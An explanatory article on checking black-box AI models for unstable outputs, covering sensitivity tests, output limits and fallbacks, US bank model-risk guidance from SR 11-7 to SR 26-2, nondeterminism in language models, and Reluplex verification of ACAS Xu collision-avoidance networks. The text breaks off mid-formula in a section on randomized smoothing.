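# Checking AI Models for Unstable Outputs: Sensitivity Tests and Output Limits

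## The two checks and how they are calculated

A black-box model is a computer model whose users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. Most modern AI models are black boxes. A neural network, the most common kind, turns an input into an output using millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples. People can usually learn little from those numbers about why the model gave a particular answer. Many models are also closed, meaning the company that owns one sells access to it but keeps the numbers private.

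People who use an AI model in a bank, hospital or cockpit have to decide whether to act on its outputs. Two checks can help, and neither requires the right answer, which users usually don't have. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs. A sensitivity test changes an input slightly and measures how far the output moves. It finds unstable outputs, which move much more than expected when the input barely changes. If a model gives two nearly identical cases very different answers, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. An output limit accepts an output only if it lies inside a range set in advance.

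Software engineers have long used black-box testing, which ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines as testing that rests mainly on an item's external inputs and outputs rather than on its code. United States bank regulators included the sensitivity test in guidance in 2011, well before today's language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly choosing the next piece of a word. Language models have made outside checks more important. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers used to make neural networks safer mostly by altering the networks themselves. Because language models are complex and many are closed, the field has moved towards guardrails. These are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs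 and block or alter the harmful ones, and an output limit is one of the simplest.

### The sensitivity test

Whoever runs the test has to choose what change to make, how to measure the distance between two inputs, how to measure the distance between two outputs, and how much movement is too much. Call the model f, the original input x and the change d. The tester runs the model once on x and once on x + d, and computes

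|f(x + d) − f(x)| / |d|

The tester divides the distance the output moved by the distance the input moved. If the ratio exceeds the threshold, the tester flags the output as unstable.

This ratio carries units, such as dollars per square metre, which makes it awkward to compare across different inputs. A relative form divides one percentage by another:

(|f(x + d) − f(x)| / |f(x)|) ÷ (|d| / |x|)

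A value of 1 means that a 1% change in the input changed the output by 1%. Economists call this quantity an elasticity. It is misleading when the original output is close to zero. For example, a profit forecast that goes from 1 dollar to 3 dollars has risen by 200%, but the 2-dollar difference is too small to matter.

For a single number, distance is just subtraction. With several numbers, the tester has to combine the differences, and the result depends on the method. Suppose a change adds 3 square metres to a house and 4 years to its age, and the predicted price moves by 14,000. Straight-line distance (the square root of 3² + 4²) gives an input change of 5 and a ratio of 2,800. Adding the two changes gives 7 and a ratio of 2,000, while taking only the larger gives 4 and a ratio of 3,500. A threshold for the ratio is therefore only meaningful for a particular distance measure. The choice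 of output distance matters too. *On the sensitivity of pose estimation neural networks* (2022) studies networks that predict a rotation from a camera image. For rotations, subtraction would put 359 degrees and 1 degree 358 degrees apart, when they differ by only 2 degrees.

The change to the input should be small enough that the right answer hardly moves, but large enough to stand out from rounding error. Inputs can be changed up or down, alone or together. For a model with twenty inputs, changing each one up once and down once takes forty extra runs, without testing any combinations. With three settings per input (down, unchanged, up), there are about 3.5 billion combinations. In practice, testers try a sample of these and miss any jump in the output that lies between the sampled points.

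Mathematicians have a name for the worst case. The Lipschitz constant of a model over a region is the largest value that the ratio takes for any two different inputs x and y in that region:

L = max |f(y) − f(x)| / |y − x|

Strictly, L is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, since there may be no largest ratio. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) distinguishes a global constant, which covers every possible input, from a local one, which covers a chosen part of the input space. For a smooth function of one input, L is the steepest slope in the region.

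The constant guarantees that the output changes by no more than L times the change in the input. For example, if a price model returns 300,000 for a house of 100 square metres, and L is 6,000 per square metre between 90 and 110 square metres, then every price the model returns in that region lies between 240,000 and 360,000. This is a proved bound, a mathematical guarantee that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region.

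Testing a model from outside cannot determine L. Each measured ratio shows only that L is at least that large, and a thousand small ratios do not rule out a huge one at an untested pair of inputs. Calculating L requires the network's internal numbers. Even with those, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that exact computation is NP-hard for networks of just two layers, so the running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with network size in the worst cases. Luo and colleagues note that estimates from sampling take little computation and are often close, but they do not prove an upper bound on L. The methods that do prove one need far more computation.

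The threshold should not be zero, because a useful model has to respond to real differences. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the same standard distinguishes stability, which means not responding to noise in the input, from sensitivity, which means responding to informative changes. Somebody has to know which changes are informative and roughly how much a price or a credit score should move. The ISO/IEC standard therefore recommends stability checks where people already expect similar answers, and advises against them for chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the input correctly lead to large differences in the output.

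### The output limit

An output limit is applied to one answer at a time, without running the model a second time. The simplest kind is a fixed range, such as requiring an estimate of a patient's body temperature to be between 30 and 45 degrees Celsius. The range can also depend on the input, with different accepted heart rates for newborns and adults, for example. A third kind limits the rate of change, such as allowing a heating controller to raise the temperature by at most 2 degrees an hour. A rate limit resembles a sensitivity test, but it compares outputs for inputs that arrived one after another, whereas a sensitivity tester makes up the second input.

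A narrow range produces false alarms, which are flags on correct outputs, while a broad one lets more errors through. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues recommended such limits, which they called action limits, for systems that bid on items or mark messages as spam. They advised making the limits broad enough to avoid false alarms. They also warned that decision thresholds set by hand may no longer fit once the model updates on new data, and the same applies to ranges.

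When an output falls outside the range, the system can reject it and take no action. It can also clamp the output, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value, so that a temperature estimate of 47 becomes 45. It can switch to a fallback, which is a simpler system, fixed action or person that takes over when a check fails. Or it can hold the output until a person has reviewed it.

Clamping is the most convenient of these and the easiest to misuse. A value far outside the range often means that something has gone wrong with the model or its input. In that case, the nearest permitted value is also wrong but looks more plausible. Clamping also removes the evidence of the problem unless the system records that it clamped the value. *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, from SE-ML's catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, advises teams to investigate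 every breach in live use as an incident and look for its root cause.

Fallbacks need as much care as the model they replace. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference* recommends falling back first to a simpler or more constrained model, then to fixed rules or a lookup table, and finally to a person or no answer. The guide also recommends writing the switching logic in ordinary software instead of leaving it to the model, and recording every switch, because a rising rate of switches suggests that the main model no longer fits its inputs. It adds that an untested fallback that activates under pressure is worse than having none.

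Human review may be the safest response for slow decisions, but Sculley and colleagues call reliance on people brittle where time is short. In a passage on obsolete code, they mention the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes. Someone who opened an alert after an hour would have been too late to prevent that loss.

### An invented example: pricing a house

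In this invented example, three models price houses from their floor area. The output limit accepts any price from 100,000 to 500,000. The sensitivity test flags any ratio above 15,000 per square metre, five times the local average of 3,000. A tester gives each model a house of 100 square metres, then the same house with 101.

| Model | Price at 100 m² | Price at 101 m² | Change per m² | Relative ratio | Output limit | Sensitivity test |
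|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 303,000 | 3,000 | 1 | accepts both | passes |
| B | 300,000 | 540,000 | 240,000 | 80 | accepts 300,000, rejects 540,000 | flags |
| C | 420,000 | 420,000 | 0 | 0 | accepts both | passes |

Suppose the only house for sale has 100 square metres. Models A and B both price it at 300,000, which is well inside the range, so the output limit accepts both prices. Only the sensitivity test's extra run, on a hypothetical house of 101 square metres, reveals that model B adds 240,000 for one more square metre. The resulting price of 540,000 is outside the range, but the output limit would catch it only if a house of that size came up. Clamping would then reduce the price to 500,000, still 197,000 more than model A's price for the same house. The sensitivity test doesn't show which of model B's two prices is wrong, but it does show that the model's prices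 around 100 square metres can't be trusted, which is reason enough to call a human valuer.

Suppose the true price of the 100-square-metre house is 250,000. Model C's answer of 420,000 was 170,000 too high, an error of 68%, but it passed both checks because the model gave the same answer twice and the answer was inside the range. Models A and B were 50,000 too high on the same house, and neither check could detect that either. A tighter range helps a little. One based on floor area, say 2,000 to 4,000 per square metre, would allow 200,000 to 400,000 for this house and exclude model C's answer, but it would also exclude the correct price of a house of the same size with a sea view. A tester could also try 200 square metres. If model C returned 420,000 again, it would probably be ignoring floor area, which is the opposite fault to instability.

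The sensitivity test can just as easily raise false alarms. Suppose the law lets owners divide a house into two flats if it is larger than 100 square metres, and buyers pay 60,000 extra for that right. The correct price is now 250,000 at 100 square metres and 312,500 at 101, because the extra metre adds 2,500 and the right to divide adds 60,000. A perfect model therefore has a ratio of 62,500, more than four times the threshold, and the test flags it. Model A, whose predictions don't reflect the law, passes. Between 100 and 100.01 square metres, the perfect model's ratio is about 6 million. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the perfect model has no finite Lipschitz constant.

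According to DataRobot's *Robustness and Stability as Dimensions of Trusted AI*, a software vendor's guide, a small change in the input should change the prediction only a little unless there is a recognised hard threshold. So testers need a list of the real thresholds in their subject, and tax and benefit rules have many.

### What changes for a language model

Some inputs, such as text, are discrete, which means they can change only in separate steps. A floor area can grow by 0.01, but the smallest change to a text is one character, and most one-character changes produce a typo instead of a slightly different sentence. Because d cannot keep shrinking for discrete inputs, there is no slope.

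There is also no single measure of the distance between two texts. Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. "A house of 100 square metres" and "a house of 1000 square metres" are only one edit apart, although the second house is ten times larger. "A 100 m² home" is many edits away from the first phrase but describes the same house. Another method uses a second neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists, but the result then depends on the second network, which is as opaque as the model under test.

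Testers mostly avoid this problem by using meaning-preserving changes, whose size does not matter. These are edits to a text, such as typos or rewordings, that leave the correct answer the same. The model's answer should not change either, so the tester can drop the denominator and count how often it changes. The difficulty is then making sure that each edit preserves the meaning, since a typo in a number, for example, generally does not.

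Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared answers using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Nicholson cautions that such measures count harmless paraphrase as change and can miss real shifts in meaning. "The price is 300,000" and "The price is 540,000" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6 even though the prices differ. "It should sell for about 300,000" gives the same price as the first sentence but has a similarity of only 0.11 to it. When answers contain a number or a choice from a list, extracting those and comparing them directly is much better.

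Repeat variation is how much a model's answers differ when the same input is repeated. DataRobot treats repeating an input as a separate test, in which a reliable model should return the same prediction each time. Language models often fail this test because, at every step, the model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software picks one partly at random. This is called sampling.

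A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the likeliest piece of text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on traffic, and the order of addition can depend on the batch size. Other people's requests can therefore shift a probability very slightly, which is enough to change the choice when two pieces of text are nearly tied, and the answers diverge from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes small rounding differences early in an answer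 growing into different chains of reasoning.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. With arithmetic routines that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Settings that enforce this repeatability cut a server's throughput by roughly a third, and according to the same paper, the companies that host models do not guarantee it. Some models do not let users turn sampling off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 accepts a temperature setting but does not apply it. Two runs of one question at temperature 0 gave the same final answer with different working.

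A sensitivity test on a language model needs a baseline. The tester repeats the unchanged input many times, then checks whether changing the input alters the answers more than repetition alone does. Nicholson did both at temperature 0 with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for exact repeats and 57% for reworded prompts. Without the first figure, a tester would attribute all of the variation to the rewording. At a temperature of 0.7, exact repeats alone reached 99%, so a test that counted every difference in wording could detect almost no additional effect from changing the input.

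The baseline also takes a fair number of runs. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in 17 of 20 repeats of the original question and in 11 of 20 runs on a reworded version. Even if the rewording had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twelve, so 20 runs of each may be too few to show that the model is sensitive to the wording.

Output limits also work for language models when the output is a number. If software can extract a price from the text, it can check whether the price falls within a set range. Free text has no such range, so guardrails for it often use another language model to classify outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, as Meta's Llama Guard does. Dong and colleagues point out that this method isn't guaranteed to be reliable, because it depends on how well the second model has learned the categories.

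## The sensitivity test in United States bank guidance, 2011 to 2026

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value their assets and estimate their loan losses. In April 2011 two United States bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on the risks of these models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it with small changes in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a more general text that does not mention the sensitivity test.

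SR 11-7 covered methods that turn data into numerical estimates. In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve wanted testing to show that a model was accurate, robust and stable. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm publication, links the guidance to banks' growing use of models, which was partly due to new capital rules. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses move together under stress.

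### What the agencies asked banks to test

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls the sensitivity test "sensitivity analysis". Where appropriate for the model, banks were to make small changes to inputs and parameter values and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. Unexpectedly large changes in the output could indicate an unstable model. The agencies did not define "small" or "expected" in numbers, so each bank had to choose its own step sizes and thresholds.

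Parameters are the numbers inside a model, such as the weight a credit-scoring formula gives to income. A bank can vary them in a formula it wrote itself, but not in a closed model.

The agencies added that varying several inputs at once could reveal unexpected interactions between them. They also recommended trying extreme values to find the range of inputs within which the model works and the conditions that make it unstable or inaccurate. Banks were to repeat the sensitivity test periodically after a model went into use, and to review every model at least once a year. In general, people with no stake in the result were to validate the model, meaning check that it performed as intended.

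### An invented example: two inputs that interact

Suppose a bank has lent 2 billion dollars in mortgages and uses a model to estimate its losses over the next year. Two of the model's inputs are the unemployment rate and house prices. Let u be the rise in unemployment in percentage points and p the fall in house prices in per cent. With every other input unchanged, the model's estimate in millions of dollars is

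loss = 100 + 4u + p + 26up

The bank's testers can't see this formula. They raise the unemployment input by half a percentage point and lower the house price input by 2%, and they expect changes this small to move the estimate by at most 5%.

| Change to the inputs | Estimated loss (millions) | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Unemployment up 0.5 points | 102 | 2% |
| House prices down 2% | 102 | 2% |
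| Both | 130 | 30% |

Each change passes the test alone, but the two together exceed the threshold six times over. If the effects simply added up, the estimate would have risen by 4 million. The other 26 million is the interaction, which the testers can calculate from the four runs:

130 − 102 − 102 + 100 = 26

The interaction comes from the formula's last term, 26up, which is zero whenever u or p is zero. A tester who starts from today's values and changes one input at a time always leaves the other at zero, and so will miss the interaction however many runs they do.

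Very small steps can also hide the interaction. Halving both steps halves the separate effects to 1 million each but cuts the interaction to a quarter of its size, or 6.5 million. With steps a tenth of the original size, moving both inputs raises the estimate by only 0.66%, which few testers would investigate.

Testers who move one input at a time can find interactions if they repeat the test from several starting points. For example, if unemployment has already risen by half a percentage point, a 2% fall in house prices raises the estimate by 27%, from 102 million to 130 million.

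The flag does not prove that the model is wrong. A borrower who loses a job can often sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt, and one who still has a job can keep paying even if the house is worth less. The bank loses most on borrowers with both problems, so a good model should contain some interaction between unemployment and house prices. Someone who knows mortgage lending has to judge whether 26 million dollars is too much for such small changes. Testing the two variables together also makes economic sense, since recessions tend to raise unemployment and lower house prices.

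Testing two inputs together takes one extra run for each pair of directions. The number of runs grows quickly with more inputs. The table below shows the counts when a tester moves each input up or down by one fixed step.

| Inputs | Runs moving one input | Runs moving two inputs | Runs for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 180 | 59,048 |
| 20 | 40 | 760 | about 3.5 billion |
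| 100 | 200 | 19,800 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

If each of n inputs can be raised, lowered or left unchanged, there are 2n runs that change one input, 2n(n − 1) that change two, and 3ⁿ − 1 that change at least one. At one run per second, testing every pair among 20 inputs takes about 13 minutes, and testing every combination takes about 110 years. Testing pairs is practical for most bank models, but it misses any jump in the output that occurs only when three or more inputs change together.

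A method that needs fewer runs is to set all the inputs at random in each run, with each input equally likely to be raised, lowered or left unchanged. On average, one run in nine will combine higher unemployment with lower house prices. Forty runs, no more than the one-at-a-time test needs for 20 inputs, have a 99% chance of including that combination. The chance falls to 78% for a jump that needs three particular moves and to 15% for one that needs five. Because the other inputs move too, a tester who sees a jump has to reset them one by one to find the cause. Their effects may also partly hide the jump by moving the output in the opposite direction.

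Testing the same model with extreme values reveals a different fault. If unemployment rises by 5 points and house prices fall by 20%, roughly the scale of the American downturn after 2007, the formula gives a loss of 2.74 billion dollars, which is more than the 2 billion the bank has lent. An output limit of 2 billion would reject this estimate, but clamping it to 2 billion would produce a forecast that every borrower defaults and every house is worthless. The test is more informative than the limit because it shows that the bank should not use the model for a severe recession.

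### Remedies, and the trouble with playing safe

Managers were to have a clear plan for using the results. Under the FDIC text, if a test suggested that a model was inaccurate or unstable in some circumstances, they could consider modifying it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. The bank in the example could refit the interaction to data from past recessions, use the model only in conditions close to today's, or give more weight to a second model. All four options in the text apply to the model as a whole. The agencies used the sensitivity test to decide whether and where a bank should trust a model, rather than to accept or reject individual estimates.

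Banks often respond to doubts about a model by making its output more cautious. The agencies considered this generally prudent, but warned that an adjustment meant to be conservative may not be conservative in practice. Suppose the bank adds a 10% margin to its estimate of 100 million dollars and sets aside 110 million. Changing either input alone moved the estimate by only 2%, so the margin looks ample. If both inputs then change together, the model's estimate rises to 130 million and the bank is 20 million short.

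In a related example from the guidance, a bank prepares for an extreme loss, such as one that occurs in only one year out of a hundred according to its model. If the model underestimates how often bad years occur, losses of that size will be more common than the bank thinks, and it will be less prepared for them. Conservative assumptions may also stop being conservative as conditions change, and too much caution leads people to discount the model's outputs. The agencies therefore wanted banks to define and measure how conservative an adjustment was, and suggested sensitivity analysis as one way to demonstrate it.

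### The replacement of April 2026

The new guidance, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. It keeps the broad structure of the old guidance, under which banks should examine a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it in use, but it is less specific about how. Testing "may include a range of activities", such as trying the model on data from outside its development sample or comparing alternative assumptions. A bank could count a sensitivity test among these activities, but the guidance does not name it. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also dropped detailed passages on benchmarking and on staff overriding a model. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies removed the annual review too.

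The omission matters most for new models. Comparing estimates with outcomes can take years, because a bank has to wait to see which of its mortgages default. A sensitivity test gives a result on the first day. It also works on closed models from outside suppliers, which banks should still validate and monitor under the new guidance.

SR 26-2 also puts less pressure on banks. The old guidance was formally non-binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that it tied many provisions to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. The Federal Reserve now states that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors will therefore not criticise a bank merely for skipping sensitivity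 tests, but they can still act if it endangers itself by relying on an unstable model.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods and excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Under that definition, a simple output limit, such as a rule that rejects any loss estimate above the amount lent, would not count as a model.

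Another footnote puts generative and agentic AI out of scope. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes language models. Agentic AI carries out tasks by taking actions, often through other software. Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance covers a conventional neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends whether to lend. The sensitivity test in SR 11-7 would have suited the language model reasonably well if the model produced a score and the bank repeated each run to measure how much the score varied on the same input.

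### The agencies' reasons and their critics

The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling technology. The agencies wanted banks to match their controls to the risks of each model. Orrick adds that, according to the industry and recent OCC comments, the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The only reason the OCC gives for leaving out generative and agentic AI is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

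The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, told the federal government in a submission that the principles of the existing guidance should apply to banks' adoption of AI (CBA (2025)). It asked the regulators to clarify how they apply, and preferred modest improvements rather than a comprehensive overhaul.

The opinion article in American Banker partly agrees with the agencies. It argues that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that always give the same output for the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use. It says the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but took a risk by not replacing it. Banks must still be able to explain to examiners how they test and monitor these systems.

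The article's particular concern is AI agents that pass their outputs to one another, because errors can then spread. Sensitivity can also compound from one agent to the next. If each of three agents turns a 1% change in its input into a 3% change in its output, a 1% change at the start becomes a change of roughly 27% at the end, although each agent might pass a test on its own. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to evaluate how one model's results affect other models that depend on them. SR 26-2 keeps a general reference to dependencies among models but does not cover agents.

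Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. This is a good argument against detailed rules for particular kinds of AI, but a weaker one against a black-box check such as the sensitivity test.

### What has followed for generative AI

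When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments but imposes no rules. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners on generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework sets no expectations for banks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework treats some principles of model risk management as useful for these systems, but allows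 the checks to be adapted to models that vary from run to run or that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring thresholds can also take account of how much variation a bank expects.

The framework also suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences of a failure rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This approach is in tension with SR 26-2, whose scope depends on the type of technology.

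State authorities have been acting separately from the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that they supervise about 79% of American banks and that in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. The same month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance.

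In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, still lists sensitivity testing among the routine checks that banks should use to reconfirm that a model is robust and stable. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, which SR 11-7 left out. Canada's bank supervisor published a guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. It covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents.

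## Proved and monitored output limits for neural networks in aircraft

Engineers have to show that an aircraft system is safe before it flies, and a neural network makes this hard because nobody can follow its calculations. Computer scientists at Stanford University used such networks' internal numbers to prove that their outputs obey certain rules for every input in a region. This method requires access to the network's internals, but it covers the inputs between the points that a sensitivity test samples. Researchers from NASA and Boeing designed a monitor that checks a network's outputs during operation and switches to a fallback when they breach a limit.

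### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

The developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, but it took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores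 for the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs, and only about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

Every output is one of five permitted advisories, so a fixed output limit would achieve nothing here. A useful limit has to depend on the input, because the advisory must suit the situation. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such rules, which they call properties. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least about 56,000 feet away and much slower than the aircraft. The third requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

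Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because the inputs vary continuously, so a wrong advisory could occur between any two tested points.

### How to bound an output for every input

The units in these networks are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is written as ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

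The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval propagation, which sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take an invented network with two units:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Both a and b can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1.

1. The smallest possible value of a − b is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.
2. The first unit turns negative values into zero, so its output is in [0, 0.2].
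3. The same steps for b − a put the second unit's output in [0, 0.2] too.
4. Adding the two ranges gives y in [0, 0.4].

This bound is correct but twice as high as it needs to be. The formula calculates the distance between a and b, which is never more than 0.2. To reach 0.4, both a − b and b − a would have to be 0.2, but one is always the negative of the other. Interval propagation doesn't account for this because it keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity.

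The error grows with depth. Suppose two more inputs, c and d, have the same range and go through the same calculation. The method again gives [0, 0.4], although the true maximum is 0.2. If the next layer calculates the distance between the two results in the same way, the method gives [0, 0.8], while the true maximum is still 0.2. The bound doubles with each such layer and reaches 12.8 after six, 64 times the true maximum. If the safe limit for this output were 1, the network would stay within it, but interval propagation could not prove that. Upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant loosen similarly when a tool calculates them one layer at a time.

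A tool can tighten the bound by dividing the input region. Splitting the ranges of a and b at 1.0 gives four smaller boxes. In the box where a is at least 1.0 and b is at most 1.0, b − a is never positive, so the second unit outputs zero and y is at most 0.2. In the box where both are at most 1.0, neither difference exceeds 0.1, so y is again at most 0.2. The other two boxes mirror these, so four calculations give the exact answer. However, halving the range of every input produces 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, which is 32 for an ACAS Xu network. For an image with 150,000 values, the number of boxes has more than 45,000 digits.

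A tool can also split the problem by the state of each unit, which is either active, when it passes on its sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the tool fixes every unit's state, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so exact methods have the same kind of worst case as those for the Lipschitz constant.

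The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of the splits by postponing them. It searches for an input that violates the property, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. At first it allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, and then it repairs these inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also uses interval arithmetic to find units that can only be in one state, which need no split. Often, after about a tenth of the units had been split, the bounds from interval arithmetic fixed the states of all the others. If Reluplex finds a violating input, it has a counterexample, and if it rules out every case, the property holds throughout the region.

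In a trial on eight simpler properties with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the algorithm to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### What Reluplex proved

The table shows the results for the ten properties. The hours are totals for all the networks tested, without the runs that timed out.

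| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
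| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

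Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and left five undecided. The completed runs took about ten days of computing.

The violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the researchers had expected the wrong behaviour. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The violation of the eighth property was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and retraining was planned to fix it.

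Reluplex can also test sensitivity by checking every possible input change within a set range. For five inputs to one network, the researchers checked whether changing each value by up to δ could alter the advisory. For three of the inputs, they proved that no change up to 0.1, the largest δ they tried, would do so. For the other two, some change of up to 0.05 altered the advisory, but none up to 0.025 did. Checks took much longer at larger δ, rising for one input from 6 seconds at 0.01 to four hours at 0.1. To give a guarantee for all inputs at once, Reluplex must analyse two copies of the network side by side, which the researchers managed only for small networks.

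These proofs have two weaknesses. First, Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It checks the accumulated error and corrects it when it gets too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee the results. Second, the properties concern only the advisories, so a separate proof would be needed to show that an aircraft following them avoids collisions.

### A statistical guarantee from random noise

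Reluplex needs a network's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee from the outputs alone, for models that choose between categories. The user makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The user then runs the model on all the copies and takes the most common answer.

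Suppose the model gives the most common answer with probability p, which is more than a half. Then the winner of the vote stays the same after any change to the original input whose straight-line length is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

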